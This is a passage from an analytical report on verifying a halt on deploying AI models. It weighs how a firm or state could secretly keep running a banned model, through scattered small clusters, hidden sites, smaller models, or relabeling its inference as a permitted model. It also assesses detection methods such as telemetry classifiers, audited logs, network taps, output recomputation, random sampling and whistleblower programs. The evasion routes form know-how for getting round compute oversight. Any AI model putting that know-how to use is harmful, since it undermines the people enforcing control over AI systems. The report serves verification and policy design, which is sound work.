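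This is less of a flaw in MIRI's treaty than it sounds, because the treaty doesn't try to stop people from running existing models. Scher and colleagues say it isn't feasible to stop people from using weights that developers have already released. But a deployment halt with the same threshold would allow a great deal of hidden inference. Lowering the limit to 8 H100-equivalents would still allow a copy of Kimi to run on one machine, and would double the number of clusters that inspectors have to find.

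### Traces of a dispersed deployment

Buying the hardware is the most visible step for a large program. Rahman expects investigators to notice when a private company spends millions of dollars on AI chips, even if it splits up the purchases. Eight thousand H100s would be hard to buy quietly, unlike thirty gaming cards from several shops.

The cheater then has to get the model to every site. Sending a 500 GB file over a 100-megabit connection takes about 11 hours, and sending it to 500 sites moves 250 TB. A courier carrying the model on drives would leave no network record. Later updates are riskier, because hundreds of seemingly unrelated addresses downloading a large file on the same night could reveal a link between them. But Rahman rates traffic monitoring as very weak against distributed training, since the data is encrypted and the sender can disguise its timing. Inference needs far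 less traffic than training. A halted model may not need updates, although the software around it probably will.

Machines also break, and 500 clusters would need about 500 repair visits a year. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* estimates that 130 such sites would keep one or two technicians busy full time, and adds that electricians, internet providers and building staff might notice an unusual installation. If a repair is delayed, the site's electricity use drops and then returns days later, which is another clue.

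Every site also holds a complete copy of the weights, which could be stolen. If a stolen copy appeared online, it would be strong evidence of a faked shutdown if it contained changes made after the halt. An unchanged copy would be much weaker evidence, since someone could have taken it years earlier. For a company whose model is worth billions, the risk of theft might be a better reason to avoid dispersal than the risk of being caught by inspectors.

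### How many people have to know

The chance of a leak grows quickly with the number of sites. If each site involves *k* people, there are *n* sites, and each person has an independent chance *p* of exposing the program in a year, then

chance of exposure = 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*kn*</sup>.

Suppose three people know about each site and each has a 0.5% chance of talking in a given year. The yearly chance of exposure is then 3% for two sites, 76% for 94 sites (the number needed for 1,500 chips in groups of 16), and above 99.9% for 500 sites. These figures are invented, and they treat people's decisions as independent, though one arrest may frighten the rest into silence. A cheater can also reduce the risk by telling the staff that the machines are rendering films. But to keep the yearly risk for 500 sites at 3%, each person's chance of talking would have to be about 1 in 50,000.

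Rahman rates whistleblower programs as highly effective against private groups and weak against states, which can threaten the people involved. Paying for reports might help. The US securities regulator gives informants 10–30% of the resulting penalty, and a bill passed by the US Senate would offer similar rewards for reporting chip smuggling. MIRI argues that a distributed run would need tens of thousands of sites and that some technician would inevitably talk. That may be true of the largest runs, but a few dozen people could probably operate Rahman's 34-site run. The two-site inference unit might need fewer than ten.

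Devices already in private hands are an exception because nobody has to buy, install or repair them for the program. If a firm's engineers keep a small model on the laptops they already use, each engineer may know only about their own copy. The firm itself might not know about the copies, which makes it unclear whether its claim to have halted is a lie. People who run a downloaded model for themselves aren't part of any hidden program.

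A company could also put a model on its customers' phones through an ordinary app update, and most customers would never notice. But the secret would be hard to keep, because the file would be on millions of phones and any security researcher who looked inside the app could find it.

### China's ban on cryptocurrency mining

Bitcoin mining in China is probably the closest real-world test of hiding dispersed computing. Miners run specialized machines that make enormous numbers of guesses per second, called the hashrate, to win new bitcoins. China was the world's largest mining country until 2021. According to Blockworks' *China Reemerges as Top Mining Hub a Year After Blanket Ban*, the central government told provinces in May of that year to prepare to end mining, and Qinghai was among the first to shut down its operations a month later. A nationwide ban followed in September.

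After the ban, China's share of the world's hashrate fell to zero in July and August 2021 in data from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance. It was back at 22.3% in September, and in January 2022 it was 21.1%, second only to the United States. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Bitcoin mining* (2022) attributes the return to a sudden increase in covert mining.

A fifth of the world's mining is unlikely to have stopped for two months and restarted in one. Cambridge gets its figures from mining pools, groups of miners who combine their guesses and share the winnings. South China Morning Post's *China may have massive underground bitcoin mining operations despite ban last year* reports that miners seem to have hidden their locations behind foreign proxy servers until they thought it was safe to reveal them. Many of the machines were probably running all along. An inspector who relied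 on that data in August 2021 would have wrongly concluded that the mining had stopped.

Bitcoin mining in China has continued since the 2021 ban. Blockhead's *China Reclaims Position as Major Bitcoin Mining Hub Despite 2021 Ban* (2025) cites an estimate that China had 14% of global mining in late 2025, the third-largest share in the world. The data firm CryptoQuant estimated 15–20%, according to TodayOnChain's *China Returns as Third Largest BTC Mining Hub With a 14% Share*. China's share is lower than in 2021, but its hashrate is much higher. Forkast puts it at about 30 exahashes (billion billion guesses) per second in September 2021, and Particle.news' *China Reemerges as No. 3 Bitcoin Mining Power* puts it at about 145 in late 2025. This is roughly fivefold growth, but the comparison is imprecise because the two figures come from different methods.

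Cambridge's researchers thought the miners mainly relied on small, scattered sites and on electricity from outside the public grid. The government's September 2021 notice targeted both. It banned small hydroelectric plants from supplying mines directly, and ordered officials to look for abnormal electricity use and trace miners' internet addresses to companies and buildings. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* describes one resulting search, in which officials in Jiangsu province found 4,502 addresses communicating with mining pools, with an average load of only about 2.4 kW each. About a fifth belonged to public bodies, universities or companies whose machines someone had hijacked, so the owners may not have known about the mining.

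Coinspeaker's *China’s Underground Bitcoin Mining Rebounds to 14% of Global Hashrate Despite Ban* reports that Canaan, which makes mining machines, earned 2.8% of its revenue in China in 2022 and 30.3% in 2024. These sales were another sign that mining was growing there, but they did not show where the machines were.

Engineers in the Russian republic of Dagestan used a more direct method, cutting off the internet in two villages without warning. Electricity use fell by 3.2 MW, about as much as 900 mining machines consume. This method might work against AI agents that depend on outside connections, but a model with a list of tasks stored on its own machine could keep working.

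Hiding an AI program differs from hiding cryptocurrency mining in China in several ways, some of which favor the inspector. The Chinese miners were thousands of separate businesses, so catching one did little to expose the rest, whereas a hidden AI program's sites have a common owner and may share suppliers, staff and software. Mining is also profitable only where electricity is cheap, and it needs little besides machines and power. The most capable AI needs expensive chips that governments already try to track.

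Other differences favor the cheater. The Chinese government was trying to stop the miners, while a state that fakes its own halt would be protecting the sites. Mining machines can only mine, so finding one nearly proves mining, but a gaming card has many innocent uses. Miners also had to stay connected to a pool, which is how Jiangsu found them, but a separate copy of a model needs no such connection.

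Most importantly, researchers could estimate the Bitcoin network's total hashrate from public records, so they knew roughly how much mining was going on worldwide and only had to work out where. No public record shows how much inference is going on, so inspectors might never learn how much they had missed.

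## Passing AI work off as other permitted computing

If a halt lets some AI chips keep running, a party with declared data centers may not need to hide any chips, because it can leave them where they are and misreport what they do. The misreported share can be tiny. For example, the 10,000-agent program's 1,500 chips would be 0.3% of OpenAI's 480,000 H100-equivalents.

### Three covers

Ordinary non-AI computing, such as weather simulation or film rendering, is the weakest cover. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) confirms earlier findings that AI and non-AI work look different in a chip's own readings, at least when nobody is disguising them. The owner would also have to explain why it was using some of the world's most expensive AI chips for work such as film rendering.

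Other permitted AI is a better cover, because image recognition and recommendation systems use the same chips for similar arithmetic. They still differ from a large language model in ways an outsider could measure. An image recognition model typically takes in pictures, returns short labels and fits in a few gigabytes, while Kimi takes in and returns text and fills about 500 GB. Memory use alone isn't enough to identify a language model, since some recommendation systems also store huge tables.

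A banned model is easiest to disguise as a permitted language model. Suppose a firm must halt its newest model but may keep serving the previous one, which has the same structure and number of weights. Both models take in and return text, and they use the same arithmetic, memory and power per token. Companies routinely shift chips between models as demand changes, so even a sudden switch looks normal. The two models differ only in the values of their weights and in what they write, and a verifier can't check either difference without getting fairly close to the owner's secrets.

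*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a MIRI working paper by Cankaya, considers an even harder case, in which the owner runs a permitted model for a banned purpose. Checking the model's identity would not help, because the model itself is permitted. This case matters if the halt bans a use, such as cyberattacks, but not if it bans a named model.

### Switching the chips off

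Cutting the power is the least intrusive check, since inspectors learn nothing about the owner's models, customers or code. It shows that the chips are running nothing, which defeats all three covers, and it needs no new technology. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey by a self-described non-expert, concludes that the tools for checking running chips aren't ready to deploy. A treaty to pause training today would therefore probably mean shutting down data centers and relying on inspectors and satellites. The same applies to a deployment halt.

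An honest party loses the value of the work its chips would have done. At $2 per chip-hour, that is $4.8 million a day for a site with 100,000 H100s. A partial shutdown costs less. If the halted model used 40% of a site, the owner has no obvious need for that 40% afterwards, and nobody has to check the chips that stay off. The owner will probably reply that demand for the permitted models has grown, which may be true.

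### Utilization and power records

Every recent Nvidia chip reports how busy it is, how much memory and power it is using, and how hot it is. Rahman and Tajdari collected nine such readings once a second from nine kinds of chip, in about 1,400 runs of training, inference and non-AI work. They used the readings to build a classifier that told training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy. Its accuracy falls against an opponent who knows how it works.

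The classifier separates training from everything else, so it can't enforce a deployment halt, which requires telling the halted model's inference from the permitted model's. It can detect training because adjusting the weights takes about twice as much computation as running the model forward, so training on a token takes roughly three times the energy of processing it in inference. Inference on two language models of the same design has no such physical difference. Rahman and Tajdari cite another system, WAVE, that separated families of inference work with 87–93% accuracy, but it made the work take 13 to 54 times as long, too slow for any commercial service to run it continuously.

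A verifier can also measure power from outside the chip. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used a sensor coil to record 23.4 hours of a chip's supply current, and fitted a statistical model only to the permitted work (idling and inference). The monitor flagged at least 99.9% of time windows containing forbidden training, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. One alarm is too few to establish a rate, but if that rate held, a site with 100,000 chips would produce over 11,000 false alarms an hour.

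Inspectors could learn what permitted work looks like and flag everything else. This might suit a halt well, since they wouldn't need a sample of the halted model. But Kimpson counted all inference as permitted, and nobody seems to have tested whether inspectors can tell one language model from another by the electrical current. The method also needs a complete and honest recording of the permitted work to start from.

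Keeping these records burdens the honest party very little, because reading the counters doesn't measurably slow the chips or reveal any weights, data or customer text. The classifier was public by late 2026, but it works only if the owner can't falsify the readings. That requires secure hardware, which Rahman and Tajdari leave as an open problem. Until that hardware exists, power and utilization records are best at exposing AI disguised as non-AI computing and at confirming that supposedly idle chips are idle.

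### Audited logs

A company's own logs can name the model behind each job, which power records can't. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project proposed making such logs the basis of public reports. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argued that AI companies should regularly report what they use their computing for, with outside auditors checking the reports. A week later Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, set out a procedure:

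1. The company logs every job, measured in chip-hours. For inference, the entry names the user, chip type, time, model and number of tokens, and includes the transcript unless the customer has an agreement that forbids keeping it.
2. People and AI systems classify the jobs by purpose, and the company estimates how much of its computing stood idle.
3. The company publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimate of the error.
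4. A third-party auditor checks them.

The purpose is to limit research that makes AI more capable. In the example report, such research takes 64% of a company's computing, customers take 19%, and 7% is idle. Auditors could use the same logs to check a halt, since every inference entry includes the name of a model. Lifland describes a related check, on whether a company has delayed its own use of a new model. For that, auditors must establish that none of the company's internal jobs run the model.

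Dean and Larsen think the basic procedure isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown. They estimate that stronger auditing could hold the error to about 6% even if companies had strong reasons to cheat. In the blog version of the proposal, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), they add that they are "not very confident in any given detail", so the 6% is best read as a goal that informed people consider reachable.

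An error of 6% is far too large for a halt, though it may be acceptable for a limit on research, where it might mean that a company used 26% of its computing instead of the 20% it reported. If the 6% applies to all of a company's computing, the error for OpenAI's 480,000 H100-equivalents would be 28,800, nineteen times what the 10,000-agent program needs. Ruling out that program at a company of this size would require an error below 0.3%.

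The logs may still deter lying, because Dean and Larsen want companies to publish the reports through channels that punish false statements, such as financial disclosures. A chief executive who could be liable for a false report has a good reason to find out what the engineers are running. Liability is a weaker deterrent against executives who are lying themselves, or against a state that controls the company and the courts.

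Audits take up the honest party's staff time and may expose its secrets, including research code and customers' text. Companies already keep some of these records for billing and planning, so they could start quickly. But in late 2026 the audited version was still a proposal, only weeks old.

### Captured network traffic

The owner under suspicion writes its own logs, so a verifier may want a record the owner can't edit. Cankaya proposes putting network taps inside the data center, which are simple devices that copy whatever passes along a cable. Each tap computes a hash of the data, a short fingerprint that changes completely if anyone alters a single character. It sends only the hash to the verifier, so the data stays with the owner.

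Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random and asks for the data behind them. If the owner has altered the data, it won't match the hashes. Confidential data never leaves the building, because the owner feeds it into isolated computers that examine it and release only an answer in a form agreed beforehand, such as whether a permitted model produced the text.

The taps show what entered and left each machine, and when, but not which model turned the input into the output. They are therefore useful mainly to supply data for recomputation.

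Cankaya expects companies and governments to accept such a system only if it costs less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. For 100,000 H100s at $40,000 each, those limits would be $400 million and $40 million. These are targets, and nobody has measured the actual cost. The owner would also have to accept continuous monitoring of everyone who enters the site, sensors for suspicious radio and sound signals, and random inspections of the equipment. The parts are supposed to be available off the shelf, but the design for the complete system was still a working draft that Cankaya had published to invite criticism.

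### Recomputing a sample of outputs

The most intrusive check tests whether the declared model produced the recorded output. A verifier reruns that model on the recorded input, using a separate machine, and compares the result with the recorded output. If the halted model produced the recorded output, the two should differ.

Honest outputs can also differ because of rounding. *DiFR* (2025) cites a test in which one model, given the same input 1,000 times with random choice switched off, produced 80 different outputs. The bit-for-bit recomputation described earlier avoids this problem, and *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* shows that it works even on a different kind of Nvidia chip from the original. *DiFR* instead measures whether the difference is larger than rounding would explain. One version compares compressed samples of the model's internal values,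 and needed only two output tokens to distinguish a model from its own 4-bit copy almost perfectly. A completely different model should be even easier to detect.

Recomputation needn't slow the service down. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) runs it on a server separate from the ones that answer customers. The check is meant to catch someone smuggling model weights out of a data center inside ordinary answers, so a company might want it for its own protection. The researchers tested it on four open models, the largest with about 30 billion parameters.

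The main drawback for the honest party is that it must expose the weights, the input and the output to the checking machine. A cryptographic proof could avoid this. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes FlashProve, a prototype released on November 2. The provider publishes a fingerprint of its weights and can then prove, without revealing the weights, that they produced a given answer.

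The Anthropic team tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model with 400 billion parameters. One H100 could prove about 110 tokens per second, so 1,000 tokens would take roughly nine seconds. The only earlier proof for that model took 14.3 hours, according to Constantin (2026) in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*. Proving an answer still takes 70 to 95 times as much chip time as producing it, but proving only one answer in 1,000 would add less than 10% to total chip time, and proving one in 10,000 would add less than 1%.

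FlashProve isn't ready for use in a treaty. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the team doesn't guarantee that the published paper, the formally verified protocol and the running code match, so someone has to check this by hand.

### How many outputs to check

A verifier can't recompute everything, but a small random sample goes a long way. If a fraction *f* of the recorded work is false and inspectors check *n* items, the chance of catching at least one false item is

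1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

Each item drawn has a 1 − *f* chance of being genuine, so the chance that all *n* are genuine and the inspectors find nothing is (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

| False share of recorded work | 30 checks | 300 checks | 3,000 checks | 30,000 checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 96% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |
| 1% | 26% | 95% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |
| 0.1% | 3% | 26% | 95% | Nearly 100% |
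| 0.01% | 0.3% | 3% | 26% | 95% |

If a fraction *f* of a company's projects are disguised AI work, about 3 ÷ *f* random checks give a 95% chance of detecting the fraud, however many projects there are. Dean and Larsen suggest that each company describe thirty randomly chosen projects in its reports, which would probably expose a large fraud but miss a small one.

If the 10,000-agent program hidden among OpenAI's 480,000 H100-equivalents has the same share of the recorded outputs as of the chips, then *f* is 0.31%, and about 960 checks give a 95% chance of catching it. The same chance of catching the 100-agent unit, which has 32 chips, requires about 45,000 checks. That is still very few for a large service. DeepSeek's 168 billion output tokens a day would make 210 million answers of 800 tokens each, so 45,000 checks would cover about one answer in 4,700. Even with FlashProve, proving 45,000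 requests of 1,024 tokens would take only about 116 H100-hours, or about $230 at rental prices. Longer texts and larger models would cost more, but computing cost is clearly not the main obstacle.

False alarms are a bigger problem. The weight-theft study set its alarm to go off on 0.01% of honest items. At that rate, 45,000 checks would produce four or five false alarms, plus about three real ones from the 100-agent unit. The inspectors would very likely see a mismatch and still not know whether anyone had cheated. The 10,000-agent program is much easier to judge, because 960 checks would find about three real mismatches and rarely produce a false alarm. Cankaya therefore wants the parties to agree in advance on a series of steps for investigating any mismatch, ending in a finding of either error or malice.

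The formula also assumes that every check works. If recomputation detected only half of the false items, the verifier would need twice as many checks, which is a minor problem when each check requires little computation. It is much more important that the verifier chooses the sample, and does so only after the owner has handed over the hashes.

### Work that nobody recorded

In the formula, *f* is a share of the recorded work. If the halted model runs on 1,500 chips and neither a log nor a tap records it, *f* is zero and so is the chance of detection, however large *n* is. Inspectors could recompute every recorded output, find them all correct, and still miss the program. Proofs have the same limit, since FlashProve can show that an approved model produced a particular answer but can't rule out another model running on the next rack.

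Lifland accordingly divides the auditors' job in two: checking that the computing they can see matches the company's description, and making sure that there is none they can't see. At a declared site, the second task is a matter of accounting for chip time:

unexplained chip-hours = chips × hours − recorded chip-hours − confirmed idle chip-hours

A site with 100,000 chips has 2.4 million chip-hours a day. The 10,000-agent program would use 36,000 of them, or 1.5%, so the account of chip-hours has to have an error smaller than 1.5% to reveal it. This is difficult because a chip's speed depends heavily on batching, so an inspector who sees only the outputs can't tell how long they should have taken. The recorded settings help because they show how many requests each chip was handling at once.

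Idle chips are the other large uncertainty. In Dean and Larsen's example, 7% of the company's computing is idle. At this site that would be 7,000 chips, more than four times what the program needs. Power readings can confirm that they are idle, but it would be simpler to unplug those that the owner doesn't need as spares.

So the checks work best together. Taps and logs commit the owner to one account of what it ran, power records limit what else it could have run, and recomputation tests the account. If any one of these is missing, the others provide much less evidence. As far as public sources show, no one had combined them in a working data center under an agreement as of late 2026.

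### The Soviet biological weapons program

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, then secretly expanded the work the treaty banned. Around 1974 it created Biopreparat, an organization that officially developed vaccines and other medical products for civilians, as some of its institutes did. Biopreparat employed tens of thousands of people. Unlike Natanz, its laboratories and factories weren't secret buildings, and much of their equipment had a plausible civilian use, because a tank that grows bacteria for a vaccine can also grow them for a weapon.

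The convention had no inspectors, so other countries could only suspect violations. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The United States suspected a weapons accident, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some respected American scientists found that explanation plausible. The argument lasted more than a decade.

Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in October 1989 and revealed what the organization was really doing, about fifteen years after its creation and ten years after Sverdlovsk. American and British experts visited four of its sites in January 1991 and left convinced that the work was military, but their hosts denied it. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the program in 1992.

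The visitors could see the equipment but could not find out what it had made the year before. AI inspectors could be better off in this respect, since they can recompute an output from last month if somebody recorded it properly.

The Biopreparat precedent is less encouraging about witnesses. If only 10,000 of its employees understood its purpose, one detailed disclosure in fifteen years is one per 150,000 person-years, compared with one per 200 person-years in the invented example for scattered AI clusters. A state that classifies the work and punishes people who talk can evidently keep many people quiet for a long time, and relabeling 1,500 chips in a data center that is already running would involve very few people.

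## Weighing the routes and judging a claimed halt

A sensible cheater picks the route least likely to be discovered among those that can support the work it wants done. An analyst who knows which route that is can look there first and judge how far finding nothing there supports the claimed halt.

### The routes side by side

The table's example is the 10,000-agent program, which needs about 1,500 H100s. In the last column, "before" means before the halt, "during" means while the cheater is setting up, and "after" means while the model runs.

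| Route | Set-up time | Extra cost | Capacity | Main trace | When it appears |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips kept out of the count | Months to years | $60 million, or about $100 million if smuggled | Perhaps 10,000 to 500,000 H100-equivalents per country or worldwide | Sales records with no matching machines | Before |
| Data center abroad | Hours with an existing contract, otherwise weeks or months | About $26 million a year in rent | Thousands of chips per contract | Contracts, payments and the provider's records | During and after |
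| Hidden site at home | Weeks in an existing building, years for a new one | A cover business and discreet cooling | About 5,000 H100s per site | Electricity, heat and construction | During and after |
| Smaller model | Days to weeks | From $3,200 to a few hundred thousand dollars | Short or supervised tasks | Training records, test results and engineers' memories | Before |
| Small clusters | Months | About $260 million more than one large site | About 20 agents per 16 chips | Purchases and people at hundreds of sites | During and after |
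| Relabeled work | Hours | The $26 million a year that the chips could have earned | A small share of a very large stock | Unexplained chip-hours and outputs that don't match | After |

Traces from before the halt are a fixed set of records and memories, and they get weaker as companies delete files and engineers change jobs. A model that is still running leaves new traces every month. Inspectors should therefore collect sales records and interview staff in the first weeks, and can spread building searches and output checks over years.

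### What a state would choose

A state's best route is probably an ordinary building at home, filled with chips the state set aside before anyone was counting. The state controls the permits, the electricity records and the police, and no foreign landlord or bank has to know about the site. One such site could hold about three times the chips the program needs.

Relabeling is faster and needs no extra chips, but it leaves the work in the buildings that foreign inspectors visit, and it is impossible if the halt cuts the power to whole sites. A data center abroad is even worse for most states, because the host government would know about it and its interests may change. The exception is a state with a close ally that would put the chips on one of its bases.

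Small clusters rank last among the routes because the program would need about 500 of them, and a state that can hide one building has no reason to hide 500. A smaller model can't replace agents that work for hours without help, but a prudent government would keep one in reserve for simpler work.

### What a firm would choose

Relabeling suits a firm best because the firm already has the chips, moving them from one model to another looks like normal business, and a few engineers can do it in an afternoon. Running a smaller model under a new name works nearly as well, and it may not even violate a carelessly worded halt.

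If a regulator switches off the firm's own sites, an existing foreign contract becomes the best option. A secret building at home is much harder for a firm than for a state, because the firm needs a landlord and a power company, and its auditors will question the rent. Smuggling makes little sense for a firm that could have bought the chips legally before the halt.

### Which routes help each other

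Two routes work well together when one removes a trace that the other would leave. A state would almost always combine uncounted chips with a hidden building, because the chips need to be housed somewhere and people would notice if counted chips went missing. Using a smaller model makes nearly every other route easier. On the optimistic estimate that a small sparse model needs 140 H100s, the program would draw about 200 kW, which ordinary commercial cooling can handle.

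Other combinations leave more traces. A firm that rents through a front company, splits the work across five providers and ships some machines abroad goes through five identity checks, uses several bank accounts and generates a customs file. If a cheater runs two separate operations, each with a 10% yearly chance of discovery, the chance that investigators find at least one in a year is 19%. If the same people run both, finding one will probably expose the other.

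### People

Secret AI research needs specialists, and outsiders can list most of them. Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of researchers are relevant to leading models. The most important ones probably number in the hundreds. If two hundred of them stop publishing and move to the same town, a foreign intelligence agency has a good chance of noticing.

Running a finished model doesn't require anyone on that list. There seems to be no public estimate of the crew's size, but one or two technicians could handle the repairs. The program would also need some software engineers, guards, someone to pay the bills, and people to set the tasks and use the answers. Twenty people is a reasonable guess, and the 100-agent unit might need only eight.

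The chance that each person talks matters even more than the number of people involved. The next table compares two rates from earlier. The rate of 1 in 200 per year is invented and might suit a firm, while 1 in 150,000 is the rough rate for the Soviet biological weapons program.

| People who know | Yearly chance of exposure at 1 in 200 | At 1 in 150,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 300 (research project) | 78% | 0.2% |
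| 20 (10,000 agents) | 10% | 0.01% |
| 8 (100 agents) | 4% | 0.005% |

Cutting the number of people involved from 300 to 20 lowers the risk of a leak by a factor of eight to fifteen, while replacing a firm's employees with a frightened state workforce lowers it by a factor of several hundred. Offering witnesses protection and rewards may therefore do more to expose a fake shutdown than adding another satellite. Scher suggests anonymous channels, asylum that extends to a whistleblower's family, and rewards like those of the US securities regulator, which has paid informants more than $2 billion since 2010.

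The difference between research and deployment may not last. Scher expects that once AI systems can do most AI research themselves, a secret research project will need only computing power.

### Money

Large sums leave records, but what counts as large depends on who is cheating. A firm's auditors would ask about $26 million a year in rent that wasn't tied to any product, while the same amount would go unnoticed in a big country's defense budget.

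A party that already owns the chips doesn't need to buy any, so the trace it leaves is a gap in its income, because 1,500 chips run day and night and no customer pays for them. Only someone with access to both the machine records and the invoices will see this gap. For rented chips, Scher proposes using financial intelligence to spot rentals and hiring. Sting operations could also catch chip owners who are willing to serve a secret project, and would make cheaters wonder whether the owner renting them chips works for the other side.

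### The use of the output

A model that serves many people is hard to keep secret because every user is a possible witness. If each of ten million users had a one-in-a-million chance per year of recognizing the halted model and telling a reporter, the chance that at least one would do so within a year would be 99.995%. Investigators can also sign up and compare the model's answers with ones they saved before the halt.

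Use inside a company is easier to hide from outsiders, but the employees who use the model can report it. If a firm keeps the model for 1,000 of its programmers and each has a 1 in 200 chance of reporting it within a year, the chance of exposure that year is about 99%. If only 20 trusted people have access, the chance is about 10%. A cheater that wants to gain more from the model usually has to give more people access, so the gain *G* and the detection chance *q* in the deterrence formula tend to rise together.

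This stops being true when a few good answers are very valuable. An intelligence service could use a hidden model to find one flaw in a rival's software, and the attack would look much the same as if a human had found the flaw.

### What silence is worth

Suppose an analyst starts with a 20% suspicion that a party is cheating. Three independent channels, say satellites, electricity records and informants, would each catch a cheater half the time. If the party is cheating, the chance that all three find nothing is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%. Honest parties sometimes set off alarms too, so suppose an honest one would produce silence 95% of the time. The chance of cheating after silence is then

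(0.20 × 0.125) ÷ (0.20 × 0.125 + 0.80 × 0.95) = 0.025 ÷ 0.785 ≈ 3%.

That is a big drop from 20%, but it depends on the 50% figure. The next table keeps the 20% suspicion and varies the size of the suspected deployment. The detection chances are guesses based loosely on how well the methods in earlier sections work at each size.

| Suspected deployment | Each channel's chance of catching it | Silence if it exists | Chance it exists after silence |
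|---|---|---|---|
| 100 MW site | 50% | 12.5% | 3% |
| 10,000 agents (2 MW) | 10% | 73% | 16% |
| 100 agents (under 50 kW) | 1% | 97% | 20% |

Finding nothing in the same three channels is good evidence against a giant site but almost no evidence against four machines in a back room. An analyst who reports finding nothing should always state what size of deployment the search could have detected.

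The channels must also fail for different reasons. Suppose 40% of cheaters are invisible to all three channels because they use home-made chips on a military base with a loyal crew. Each channel still catches half of all cheaters if it catches five in six of the visible ones. But the chance that all three miss a cheater is now about 40% instead of 12.5%, and the chance that someone is cheating when no channel has detected anything is almost 10%, three times as high. Adding more channels with the same blind spot would hardly change either figure.

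This is a danger with the methods now under discussion. Baker and colleagues describe six "largely independent" layers of verification: security features in the chips, network taps, sensors that measure things like power, whistleblower programs, interviews, and national intelligence. But equipment built into or attached to chips can't monitor chips that verifiers don't know about, so the hardware layers can all miss the same hidden site. Whistleblowing and interviews both depend on an insider who is willing to talk or lies badly.

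*There is no need for mutually trusted chips* is more hopeful about layering detection methods. A covert cheater fails if it slips even once, so a defender can keep adding methods until cheating is no longer worthwhile. This works well for random checks on recorded outputs, where each check is another chance to catch a mismatch, but less well when the added methods all cover the same places.

### What false alarms cost

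With the figures above, an honest party sets off an alarm 5% of the time. If the analyst initially puts the chance of a fake halt at 20%, an alarm raises it to about 81%. If the initial estimate is only 2%, an alarm raises it to 26%, so about three in four accusations would be wrong.

Repeated checks also make a false alarm more likely. An honest party that goes through this process every three months for five years has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. Each could lead to an intrusive search, a dispute between governments, or sanctions against a party that kept its promise. Parties have less reason to be honest if they may be punished anyway.

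Frequent false alarms also help cheaters, who can point to past mistakes and claim that their own case is another one. The best response to a single alarm is usually a second check that uses a different method. For example, if a power reading looks odd, inspectors should visit the building before anyone speaks publicly about it.

### A state with a large domestic chip stock

A hypothetical state makes some of its own AI chips. It has declared 1.1 million H100-equivalents and says it has stopped running three named models, while other AI keeps running. Inspectors may enter civilian data centers but not military bases. After a year, nobody has found evidence of cheating.

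**The verdict depends on the scale of the suspected deployment.** The state is probably not still serving the models to the public or running them in a giant hidden data center, and other governments can reasonably act on that. It may still be running 10,000 agents somewhere; if the initial suspicion was 20%, the search lowers it only to about 16%. The search provides almost no evidence about whether it is running 100 agents. It would therefore be honest to report no evidence of a breach, but not to certify that the models are off everywhere.

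**The first request should be for factory and sales records** from several years before the talks, including records of rejected chips. They limit how large the hidden stock can be, and they get harder to obtain with time. They can't settle the case alone, because the 10,000-agent program needs only 0.14% of the declared stock and no count of chips is likely to be that exact. The problem would be worse with the United States, whose five largest owners hold about 14 million H100-equivalents by Epoch AI's estimate, so an error of 0.1% would be 14,000 H100-equivalents.

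The next request should be for short-notice visits to buildings with suitable power supplies. Scher notes that the Chemical Weapons Convention gives members a right to such visits at any facility, which the host cannot refuse, but that no member has ever used it. An unused right probably deters few cheaters, so the parties should start making routine visits early, when a request doesn't yet amount to an accusation.

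Bases are the hardest places to check. In the comments on *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, one reader objects that inspectors won't have access to classified sites because national security agencies will resist. Another replies that chip controls could keep significant numbers of chips out of those sites. That reply is reasonable for a project with 100,000 chips, but 1,500 chips could get past the controls.

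A refusal to open a base to inspectors is weaker evidence of cheating than it seems. If an honest state would refuse 60% of the time, because it has other secrets there, and a cheating state would refuse 90% of the time, a refusal raises the probability of cheating from 20% to 27%. A detailed account from a defector would change that estimate much more, especially if the defector named a building whose electricity use matched the account.

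A few thousand missing chips would also raise suspicion, but they wouldn't prove a breach. Epoch AI's median estimate is that about 660,000 H100-equivalents have been smuggled into China, and the government may not know where they all are. Its response would be further evidence, since disputing the count for six months is more suspicious than helping to look for the chips.

### A firm with rented foreign capacity

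A hypothetical American firm says it has stopped running Model X after an accident. It rents 3,000 GB200s in Malaysia under a contract it signed before the halt, and says they now serve an older, permitted model. Its regulator suspects that some of them still run 10,000 agents on Model X, which would take about 310 chips, or a tenth of the site.

The regulator should first request a list of all the firm's contracts for computing power, including those of subsidiaries and affiliates. An executive who is personally liable for errors should sign it. The firm should also authorize its cloud providers and banks to answer the regulator directly. Without the list, the regulator may inspect the wrong data center. King found that even legal rentals are not on record for China as a whole.

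The provider's records show that the chips are as busy as before the halt, but the older, permitted model would keep them just as busy, so this doesn't establish that Model X is still running or that it has stopped. The regulator therefore picks 30 recorded outputs at random and reruns the permitted model on the same inputs. If a tenth of the recorded outputs came from Model X, the chance of finding at least one mismatch is 96%.

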